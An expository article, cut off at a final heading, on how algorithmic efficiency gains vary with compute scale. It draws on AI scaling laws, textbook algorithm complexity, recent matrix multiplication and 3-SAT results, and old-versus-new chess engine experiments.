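# How Algorithmic Efficiency Gains Vary Across Computing Scales

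## What it means for efficiency gains to depend on scale

An algorithm is more efficient the less computation it needs to produce a given result. The efficiency gain from many improvements changes with the amount of computing involved, so no single number describes it. Programmers and researchers still tend to report an improvement as one number, such as "three times as efficient."

In a hypothetical case, an old program needs 100 units of computation for an easy result and 1,000,000 for a hard one, while a new program needs 50 and 10,000. The gain is a factor of 2 for someone who wants only the easy result and a factor of 100 for someone who wants the hard one. Both figures are correct, but their average would not match either person's gain.

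### Measuring a gain

AI researchers measure computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. For language models, a standard approximation is 6NT, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and T is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fits its experimental curves from 10^16 FLOPs upward, while *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, puts the largest current training runs at about 10^26 FLOPs, ten billion times as much.

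Language model performance is usually measured by the loss, an average penalty that is high when a model gives low probability to the token that comes next. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor that no model can go below. Gundlach and colleagues put that floor at 1.9 for their data, and the earlier fits they survey range from 1.68 to 2.01. The reducible loss is the loss minus this floor, the part that better or longer training can still remove.

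A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training compute rises. The usual form appears in Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Leaving aside a choice of units, it is

loss = E + A·C^(−a)

where E is the floor, C is training compute, A is a constant and a is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss falls. These exponents are small. With a = 0.1, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss. This flatness matters later on, because it means that a slight improvement in loss can be worth a great deal of compute.

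The compute-equivalent gain is the compute an old algorithm needs for a given result, divided by the compute a new one needs for the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that otherwise have little in common, such as prompting methods and tool use. They estimated that most of those they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute. An improvement is scale-invariant if its gain is the same at every compute level, and scale-dependent if the gain rises or falls with compute. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOPs. At 10^25 FLOPs, the gain would still be 2 if the improvement is scale-invariant, but might be 1,000 if it is scale-dependent.

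### The parallel-curve test

A plot of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, shows which kind of improvement a new algorithm provides. The old and new algorithms each have their own curve. A horizontal line at a given level of performance meets the new curve at some budget K and the old curve at some budget C. The distance between those two points is log C − log K, which equals log(C/K), the logarithm of the gain.

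The gain is the same at every scale exactly when the horizontal distance between the curves is constant. It grows with scale if the curves spread apart towards the high-compute end and shrinks if they draw together. If the curves cross, the gain passes through 1, and on one side of the crossing the new algorithm is worse than the one it replaced.

Anson Ho uses much the same picture to explain scale dependence in a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) writes it as an equation, in which a model's capability is k·log(compute) + b. Better algorithms can raise b, which shifts the line sideways, or raise k, which makes it steeper. The paper's main estimate of progress assumes that only b changes. The paper says that k might change instead, but that there were too few frontier models at widely different budgets to find out.

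The vertical gap between two loss curves is a poor guide to whether an efficiency gain changes with scale. Suppose both algorithms have a scaling exponent of 0.1 and the new one needs half the compute to reach any given loss, so the efficiency gain is exactly 2 at every scale. At any given compute budget, the new algorithm's reducible loss is then about 7 per cent lower. The gap is roughly 0.13 when the old algorithm's reducible loss is 2, but only roughly 0.03 when that loss has fallen to 0.5. The two curves therefore appear to merge on an ordinary plot of loss, which a reader could easily mistake for a shrinking efficiency gain.

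The choice of vertical units does not affect the test. Replacing the loss with an exam score or a chess rating, or stretching the axis, leaves the horizontal distances unchanged as long as better performance is still plotted higher. This is much of why the compute-equivalent gain is useful outside AI. However, if the old algorithm levels off below the performance that the new one reaches, no budget C lets the old algorithm match it, and the gain is undefined.

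### When both curves are power laws

Suppose the old algorithm's reducible loss is A·C^(−a) and the new algorithm's is B·K^(−b), with C and K the two budgets. They perform equally well when

A·C^(−a) = B·K^(−b).

One can solve this for either budget. Fix the old budget C and solve for K, and the gain is

C/K = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

Fix the new budget K and solve for C, and it is

C/K = (A/B)^(1/a) · K^(b/a − 1).

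If the exponents are equal, both powers are zero and the gain is the same at every compute budget, with B smaller than A making it a fixed improvement. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. Both formulas always give the same direction of change, since 1 − a/b and b/a − 1 have the same sign, but the rates differ. If b is twice a, a hundredfold increase in the old budget multiplies the gain by 10, and a hundredfold increase in the new budget multiplies it by 100.

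Comparing what each program can do with its budget resolves this apparent contradiction. Here is the invented example again, with the values between the easy result and the hard one filled in by assuming that both programs follow power laws.

| Units the old program needs | Units the new program needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 188 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 707 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 2,659 | 38 |
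| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The gain "at 10,000 units" depends on which program has that budget. If the old program has 10,000 units, the new one can match its result with 707, a gain of 14. If the new program has 10,000 units, the old one needs a million to match it, a gain of 100. The second gain is larger because the new program reaches a harder result on the same budget, and in this example the gain is larger for harder results. Multiplying the budget by ten also moves the new program further down the table than the old one, so the gain rises faster when measured against the new program's budget.

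Published definitions differ in how they index the gain. Gundlach and colleagues index it by the old algorithm's budget. Chen and colleagues index it either by the loss or by the standard model's budget, which is again the old one. Davidson and colleagues start from a model that already has the enhancement and ask how much extra training would have produced the same improvement without it, which amounts to fixing the new budget. Anson Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), complains that people often conflate the two measures, and Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), proposed taking both for chess programs because he expected them to differ. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 to the LSTM, an older type of language model, and 0.093 to its successor, the Transformer. With those exponents,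 a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about 7 when counted in the LSTM's budget and by about 15 when counted in the Transformer's.

The derivation is exact, but real curves only approximate power laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a single exponent fits its training data badly, with a slope of about 0.115 at small scale and about 0.032 at large scale. Even with a single exponent, adding a floor to the formula changed the fitted value from 0.044 to 0.065, a shift nearly as large as the difference between the LSTM and the Transformer. Comparing exponents from different studies therefore gives only weak evidence about how two algorithms differ. A comparison needs both algorithms on the same data, over the same range of compute, with the same floor.

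Not every scale-dependent gain comes from a better exponent. Gundlach and colleagues show that when developers change how they divide compute between model size and training text, the gain first shrinks and then grows as total compute increases.

### Reference points and the appearance of steady progress

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the performance threshold and the reference algorithm, which is the older method in the comparison. Ho notes in a 2024 essay that in computer vision, estimates of how quickly the required compute halves can differ by a factor of ten depending on the threshold. The choice of reference algorithm can matter even more.

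If a third program needs half as much computation as the new program at every level, its gain over the new program is 2 for both easy and hard results. Its gain over the old program is 4 for easy results and 200 for hard ones. If nobody invents anything further, but users buy bigger computers each year and move from easy results to hard ones, efficiency measured against the old program will seem to improve every year, even though it stays constant when measured against the new one.

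Gundlach and colleagues make this argument about language models. Compute budgets in AI have risen steeply for more than a decade, so a trend in efficiency over that period could come from a stream of new ideas or from a few old ideas whose advantage widened as budgets grew. Researchers therefore can't infer the rate of invention from the trend alone.

### Where the gains might lie

The simplest possibility is that gains are the same at every scale. Chen and colleagues describe this as the conventional wisdom about changes to a network's architecture, which people have generally expected to improve the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, is a plausible example. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common in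 today's models.

Gains might instead rise with scale. The same Epoch AI article cites multi-query attention, a memory-saving design that does very little for small models but a lot for large ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), found that the techniques they had classed as compute-dependent hurt their smallest models but matched the baseline as the models grew. This is better evidence that the techniques improve with scale than that they eventually produce a gain. The rise can also be gradual. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs for a model that grows deeper during training, and they project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25.

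Gains that shrink with scale get less discussion, though people who train large models know them well. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones. Filtering the training text may be an example. Forethought cites a paper arguing that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

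Those three patterns are properties of the algorithms, but a fourth possible pattern depends on the people who write them. Gains may concentrate at the compute levels that have received the least research attention, meaning the effort spent making algorithms work well at a given level. Researchers presumably find the easy improvements first, so more of these should remain at levels that few people have worked on.

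That description is ambiguous because it fits both the frontier and the smaller scales that researchers have left behind. Nobody could tune an algorithm for 10^25 FLOPs before someone could afford that much compute, so each newly reached scale starts out more or less unexplored. Forethought models progress this way, with pools of improvements that "unlock" as budgets pass certain sizes and that researchers gradually use up. At smaller scales, few people keep trying to get the most out of old machines once larger ones arrive. Christiano notes that a comparison on old hardware will understate software progress to the extent that people stopped working on that task.

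The two readings lead to opposite predictions about where new research will help most. If researchers have neglected the largest compute budgets, new work should yield the most there and little at small budgets, where the easy improvements have already been found. If they have instead neglected the small budgets they used to work at, new work should yield surprisingly large gains there. Both readings could be true, in which case new work would yield the least at the intermediate budgets where most researchers now run their experiments.

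Researchers turn their attention to frontier scales as the compute becomes available, so the improvements possible there soon show up in the historical record. At a scale researchers have abandoned, the record will show little progress whether or not there were improvements to find. Comparing old and new algorithms on a small compute budget therefore can't show whether improvements were missed or never existed. The only way to find out is for someone to return to that scale and look for them.

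Textbook algorithms provide the clearest evidence of how efficiency gains depend on scale, because their gains can be calculated for every problem size. Time-leap experiments run old and new programs on old and new hardware to separate software progress from hardware progress in tasks such as chess and logic puzzles. Statistical studies look for trends across published AI models, while controlled training experiments compare methods directly, though mostly with small amounts of compute. Contests at a fixed small scale come closest to testing how much renewed attention can improve efficiency at that scale.

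## The record of textbook algorithms by problem size

Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's efficiency by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. A simple way to put n names in alphabetical order is to compare every name with every other, which takes roughly n²/2 comparisons. Asymptotic complexity keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops the number in front of it, so a count of 0.5(n² + n) steps becomes O(n²), or "order n squared". Merge sort, which scales better, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the two halves in one pass. After about log₂ n rounds of halving, only single names remain, and each round of merging takes about n steps, so the total is O(n log n).

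Switching from an algorithm that takes n² steps to one that takes n log₂ n steps gives a compute-equivalent gain of n/log₂ n. Here "the same result" means a correct answer to a problem of size n. The gain grows with problem size because n rises much faster than its logarithm.

| Names to sort | Steps at n² | Steps at n log₂ n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
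| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million |

On a machine that carries out a billion steps a second, the largest job takes about 30 years with the slow method and 30 seconds with the fast one. With a thousand names, both methods finish within about a millisecond, so nobody would notice the difference.

Dropping the constants is safe only when n is large. If each step of merge sort took 100 times as long as a step of the simple method, the two would tie at about 1,000 names, and the simple method would be faster for shorter lists. At a billion names, merge sort would still be more than 300,000 times faster.

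### From discoveries to yearly rates

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) applied this kind of calculation to a large part of computer science. They reviewed 57 textbooks from 11 subfields and more than 1,137 research papers, and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

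To get a yearly rate, they divided the old algorithm's operation count at a chosen n by the new one's and spread the ratio over t years:

yearly rate = (old operations / new operations)^(1/t) − 1.

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the problem size, n. Suppose one discovery in 40 years took an algorithm family from n² to n log n. Its average improvement is 12 per cent a year when n is a thousand, 31 per cent when n is a million and 54 per cent when n is a billion.

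Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with SPECInt, a standard benchmark of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. They used the same hardware growth rate for every problem size, whereas the algorithmic rates rise with n. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, they put the total hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, which is a little over 30 per cent a year.

| Problem size n | Median family's yearly improvement | Families that outpaced hardware |
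|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family overtakes hardware at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion. These results don't depend much on how one draws up the list of families. The draft, which had 128 families instead of 113, gave shares of 17, 30 and 45 per cent and an overtaking point of 1.23 trillion.

Rates of improvement vary widely around the median. Just under half of the families show little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. Most of the progress in this faster group came from replacing exponential algorithms with polynomial ones. The step count of an exponential algorithm multiplies by a fixed factor each time n grows by one, whereas that of a polynomial algorithm grows only as a power of n.

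Algorithms for nearest-neighbour search, the task of finding the stored item closest to a query, have improved more for large problems than for small ones. Sherry and Thompson report improvement by a factor of 15 at n = 100 and about 4 million at n = 100 million. These figures fit a move from checking all n items to a search that takes about log₂ n steps, since 100/6.6 is about 15 and 100 million/26.6 is about 3.8 million.

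### What the operation counts leave out

Sherry and Thompson counted only improvements in asymptotic complexity, and the gain from such an improvement grows with n by definition. Their method therefore guaranteed that the rates of improvement they found would rise with problem size. They could not have known beforehand how many algorithm families had improved or by how much.

The same rule also excludes progress that matters at small sizes. Making a sorting routine three times faster at every n, for example, is a scale-invariant improvement, so it is left out of this record. The 6 per cent median at n = 1,000 could therefore be well below the progress that users with small problems saw.

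The estimated gains could also be too high if the newer algorithms have larger constants. Only 11 per cent of the papers stated the number of steps outright, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the counts from the published pseudocode where they could. Counting sort, for instance, is O(n), but its pseudocode has four loops over the data, so they counted 4n steps. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of families. At n = 1 million, the gains were nearly identical with and without the constants.

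That is good evidence for the families they could measure. The remaining 35 per cent are a concern because, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge, the most complicated algorithms are the hardest to count and the most likely to have large constants. The check also used only one problem size. A tenfold rise in the constant would hardly matter to a 50,000-fold gain, but it would cut a 100-fold gain to tenfold.

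Worst-case counts can also be misleading. Quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, takes about n log n steps on a typical list but about n² on the worst one, so by this standard it is no better than comparing every pair. Sherry and Thompson chose the worst case because papers report it most often and it requires no assumption about what inputs are typical. They left out approximate algorithms and methods that only save memory or spread the work over more processors. Their record therefore omits much practical progress, including most of the improvements that made solvers for logic problems useful.

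### Crossover sizes and fast matrix multiplication

Suppose an old algorithm takes p·n^a steps and a new one takes q·n^b, where b is smaller than a but q is larger than p. The new algorithm wins only when n exceeds

(q/p)^(1/(a − b)).

A new algorithm with a lower exponent but a larger constant than the old one is faster only above a certain problem size, called the crossover size. If the new constant is ten times the old one and the exponents differ by 1, the crossover is at n = 10. If the exponents differ by 0.1, it is at n = 10 billion. A small improvement in the exponent is therefore useful at practical sizes only if the constant barely increases.

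Matrix multiplication is the standard example. The school method multiplies two N × N tables of numbers in about N³ steps. Splitting each table into four blocks turns the problem into eight smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, using more additions. When his method is repeated for the smaller multiplications, the number of steps grows as about N^2.81 instead of N³.

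Strassen's method has practical uses, but programmers usually apply it for only a few levels before switching to the ordinary method. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites effective versions for graphics processors, one of which uses four levels. Each level removes an eighth of the remaining multiplications, so four levels reduce them by a factor of at most 1.7.

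Later algorithms have much lower exponents but no known practical use. Most refine a method that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of that method or its successors. The latest refinements are tiny. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the exponent by 0.00001776, to about 2.37116. Even if the constant factor had not grown, multiplying million-by-million matrices would be only 0.025 per cent faster, and N would have to be about 2^56,000 for the speed to double.

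In October 2026 OpenAI proved a much larger improvement, to an exponent of 9/4. The proof was among 722 manuscripts that the company released together, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists it as one of those formalised in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof first covered the complex numbers, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a version for every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. OpenAI's proof shows that such algorithms exist but does not construct one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which the result would be competitive.

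Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then built an explicit algorithm. Its main ingredient recovers c + 2 products of polynomials, some of them only in part, from c multiplications. For each choice of c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, below the old record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. It reaches 9/4 only in the limit. Getting close to the formula's value for any given c also takes many variables and many rounds of the construction. These all go into one fixed block identity, which the algorithm applies recursively. Pass calls the result "galactic", the usual term for an algorithm whose constants are so large that it could be faster only on impractically large inputs.

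The yearly-rate method would still count this as progress. For a matrix with a billion entries, where N is about 31,600, the calculated gain over N³ with constants dropped would rise from about 680-fold at the previous best exponent to about 2,400-fold at 9/4, although nobody can multiply such a matrix any faster as a result.

### The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT

For problems that only exponential algorithms can solve, the record errs in the other direction. The best-known of these is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n attempts. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives 2^(0.4092n) as the best earlier bound for a method that uses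 no randomness.

Leaving aside smaller factors, that improvement cuts the work for 100 variables from about 10^30 steps to about 2 trillion, which a machine doing a billion steps a second could finish in 35 minutes. With 1,000 variables, the better method still needs about 10^123 steps, which no computer could carry out. Sherry and Thompson score a change from one impossible running time to another as zero, and the smallest size they compare is 1,000, so their figures omit this kind of progress even though it makes small problems solvable.

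In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If it is true, researchers can keep lowering the exponent, but never below some fixed fraction of n. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assume the hypothesis.

It is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. The core of the second, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), came from an internal Claude model working without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying settings, which is a harder task. Their running time is

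2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction multiplying n in the exponent now shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every possibility. The exponent would fall to half of n at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77, and would fall below 0.4092n only beyond roughly 2^470 variables.

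The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin calculated the problem size at which the main term of Anthropic's bound overtakes the best earlier algorithms. For 3-SAT in general, he first put the crossover at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, then reduced it to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with a sharper analysis. For formulas with only one clause per variable, which are easier, he lowered the crossover from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write down even the smallest of these formulas.

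Anthropic's paper had left several constants without values. Majdoddin showed that one of them can be 30 and another is at most 810, both ordinary sizes. The crossover is so large because of the recursion the algorithm uses to save work. The algorithm turns the formula into a network and shrinks the problem recursively. Each level roughly squares the number of nodes in the network, but reduces the exponent, counted per bit of the network, only to about 0.71 of its previous value. For general 3-SAT, that exponent has to fall to around one ten-thousandth, which takes about 25 levels. Squaring a number 25 times multiplies its number of digits by about 34 million.

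OpenAI's version is no more practical. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm in the main text tries every setting of the variables on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does the same below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. On a 100-variable formula, trying every setting takes about 6 × 10^17 times as many steps as the best earlier method. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore far below 1 at any usable size, though it grows without limit as n increases.

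A better version might have a lower crossover. Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that the result opens the possibility of much more efficient computing (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). But Majdoddin proved that, under his cost model, a broad class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's cannot reach a crossover on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever their constants. His proof does not rule out a more general type of construction, which nobody has yet found.

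The speed-up also does not carry over to every hard problem. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recovered many of the results that had assumed the hypothesis, with a very small loss in the exponent, from an older and weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict.

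### Neglect and the families that never improved

Sherry and Thompson suggest several reasons why almost half of the algorithm families they studied hardly improved. Researchers may have paid these families little attention, the algorithms may already have been optimal, or the problems may still be intractable at the sizes considered. Sherry and Thompson do not say how many families each explanation covers.

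If neglect is a common reason for a family's lack of progress, it counts against the idea that past progress has been concentrated where researchers worked least, because the neglected families would be the ones with the least progress. But as with abandoned scales, a flat record doesn't show what remains to be found. Neglect here also means a lack of attention to a problem, whereas the idea concerns attention to a scale. And no family in the sample was wholly neglected, because each had to appear in a textbook and have at least one research paper about it.

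Some individual histories suggest that researchers find the easy gains soon after they start looking. For example, the maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 with a solution that took n³ steps. By 1982 researchers had found algorithms that took n², then n log n and finally n steps. No further asymptotic improvement is possible, because any exact method has to read all n numbers. The wider record looks similar. Researchers improved 34 per cent of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, and the rate fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson think the easy discoveries may have run out, but they also mention that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits and that approximate methods may have drawn researchers away.

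Matrix multiplication shows that such a slowdown can mean one method is nearly exhausted while a much larger improvement remains possible. Between 1990 and 2026, refinements of Coppersmith and Winograd's method lowered the exponent from about 2.3755 to 2.3712, in ever smaller steps. OpenAI's proof started from polynomial multiplication instead and lowered the exponent by another 0.121, about 28 times as much. That improvement applies only to matrices far too large for anyone to multiply.

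## Chess programs old and new on fast and slow machines

Nobody can work out from a chess program's code how well it will play, so measuring how much computation a newer program saves means running it against an older one. The result includes the constant factors and practical tricks that the textbook record leaves out. Chess programs, or engines, look ahead through possible moves and replies, give the positions they reach a numerical value, and choose the move that leads to the best position against good replies. Each position an engine examines is a node, so nodes per move is a convenient measure of its compute. One move by one side is a ply.

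### Elo ratings and the chess record

In the Elo system, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A player whose rating is x points above an opponent's should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan puts the expected score for a player with a 200-point rating lead at just under 76 per cent. The same formula gives 91 per cent for a 400-point lead. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2,500, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, peaked at 2,851.

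Few tasks have had a single measure of performance for as long as chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings go back to 1984, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of its best engine rose fairly steadily until 2018. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put the rise at about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. The one notable jump came in 2008, when the association moved to faster computers just as a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The hardware change added 120 points to the average program's rating. Even accurate ratings can't be used to separate software gains from hardware gains when programs are rated on the computers of their time.

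Elo ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan argues that a strong engine could probably draw some games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If it could draw one game in ten, no opponent could earn a rating more than about 510 points above it by playing it. Near such a ceiling, ratings would have to rise more slowly, however much compute the newer engines saved.

### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which grew out of a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, Christiano split progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third is the hardest to measure because an engine designed for a fast machine will perform best on a fast machine. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

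His design calls for two matches between engines from very different years, each about the best of its day. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it catches up.

As an illustration, Christiano supposed that the new engine might need only 1 per cent of the old hardware to match the old engine, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. The first result is a gain of 100, which measures absolute improvement at the task the old engine's programmers were working on. The second is a gain of 10,000, which combines absolute improvement with adaptation. Dividing the second gain by the first leaves a factor of 100 for adaptation. In the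 parallel-curve test, the two matches measure the horizontal distance between the engines' curves at the old standard of play and at the modern one.

A difference between the two ratios shows that the gain depends on scale, but not that anyone adapted anything. Searching d plies ahead takes roughly b^d nodes, where b, the effective branching factor, is how many times larger the search gets with each extra ply. A typical position offers 30 to 40 moves. Regan explains that alpha-beta pruning, which skips a move once a single reply shows it is bad, lowers b only to about 6. Later methods that search unpromising moves less deeply can bring it under 2. Any reduction in b saves more the deeper the engine looks, just as a better sorting method saves more on longer lists.

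*Some fun with Komodo 8*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, describes a 100-game match between Komodo 8 (2014) and Shredder 6 (2002), both searching to a nominal depth of ten plies. The engines finished almost level. Shredder searched an average of 2.33 million nodes per move and Komodo 64,000, which is a 36-fold efficiency gain if a node takes both engines the same amount of computation. That is a factor of 1.43 per ply. If the same factor held at 20 plies, the gain would be about 1,300-fold.

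### A new engine with less and less compute

Hippke (2020) had already run most of the first match in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Hippke limited how many nodes Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of its type, could search. The experiment simulated 10,000 games against slower copies of Stockfish 8 and a series of older engines, then matched each node limit to the speed of real processors and the years they appeared.

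Hippke studied hardware overhang, in which computers are already fast enough for a task but the available algorithms are too poor to do it. A better algorithm can then run immediately on machines people already own. The overhang in chess was large. Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips in 1997.

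The advantage of newer chess programs over the engines of each period peaked at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on still slower machines from the 386 era.

Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the work and described the method in full. It started from a published rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on a known processor and calculated how many nodes per move that involved. It then had the engine play against itself with half the thinking time, halving the time again for each new match. In the selection below, each row has one-sixteenth of the compute of the row above.

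| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.09 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Gaining 100 rating points takes about 16 times the compute at the top of this table and less than 1.4 times at the bottom. The number of points attributed to hardware and to software therefore depends on where on the curve one measures.

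In the second study, Hippke used measured search speeds instead of general processor benchmarks and found that Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997, not 1994. Ordinary PC engines reached it in about 2006, so the overhang was still roughly ten years, though the first version had implied closer to 15. Neither date is precise. Hippke allows for an error of a factor of a few in matching speeds to years, and the comparison with Kasparov depends on ratings from games between computers meaning the same as ratings from games between people. Regan says computers and people do not share a rating system.

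The advantage shrank on the slowest machines. If software gains were the same at every scale, it should have kept growing with older engines, because they had missed more years of improvement. Hippke argues that a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm, and that the gain there would probably stay below three orders of magnitude however good engines became.

Another explanation is that programmers may not have tuned their engines for slow machines. In a comment under the second study, Christiano asked whether the curve's shape was fundamental to chess or reflected the speeds at which programmers had tuned their engines. Hippke replied that the respected competitions use games of several minutes to 90 minutes, while developers mostly test changes in games of about 30 seconds, which still involve a few million nodes per move. Hippke thought nobody optimises for fewer nodes than that.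 Running Stockfish unchanged on an old processor might be inefficient by a factor of a few.

One comparison suggests that newer engines can also suit small amounts of compute. Hippke added results for Houdini 3, a 2013 engine three years older than Stockfish 8. Cutting the search from about four million nodes per move to about 65,000 lowered Houdini's rating by 713 points and Stockfish's by only 466, though the two programs may not count nodes in the same way.

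### An old engine with more and more compute

The second match was much harder to run. Christiano and Hippke both wanted to use Fritz, a leading engine of the 1990s, but versions from before 2001 can't connect to current testing software. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke instead used Rebel 6.0, from a series that was among the strongest in the world in its time. Rebel played Stockfish overnight on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games.

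Losing every game shows that the gap in strength was very large, but it can't show how much extra compute would have closed it. Rebel's rating on a 1990s processor was 1,129 points below Stockfish's modern rating, and by the Elo formula a gap that size would produce only about three draws in 1,000 games.

Hippke then compared engines closer together in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The software gain was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of compute, and the hardware gain to about three. Hippke instead measured the gains in Elo, and found that eight times the compute closed 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, leaving 50 to 70 per cent for software.

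All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed without testing that longer games would give a similar answer. The experiment also covers only one of Christiano's two matches. It leaves out the one in which Stockfish 13 is slowed down to play Stockfish 3 on a 2013 compute budget, and we can't tell how much of the 32 is adaptation without that match.

In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran a smaller test after hearing two strong players claim that engines had improved only because computers had. He put Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a desktop about 50 times faster. Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Six games are very few, but they were enough to refute the players' claim, and they suggest a software gain well above 50-fold over eight years.

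Deep Blue provides some evidence of how well old algorithms perform with a lot of hardware. Regan recounts two forecasts from 1990. The builders of its predecessor, Deep Thought, projected that searching 14 or 15 plies, with extensions beyond 30 for critical lines, would bring a rating of about 3,400. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from their own self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The outcome fell between the two forecasts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but Regan estimated its rating at 2,850, give or take 190, based on the quality of its moves in 1997.

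### Would new software have won the 1995 championship?

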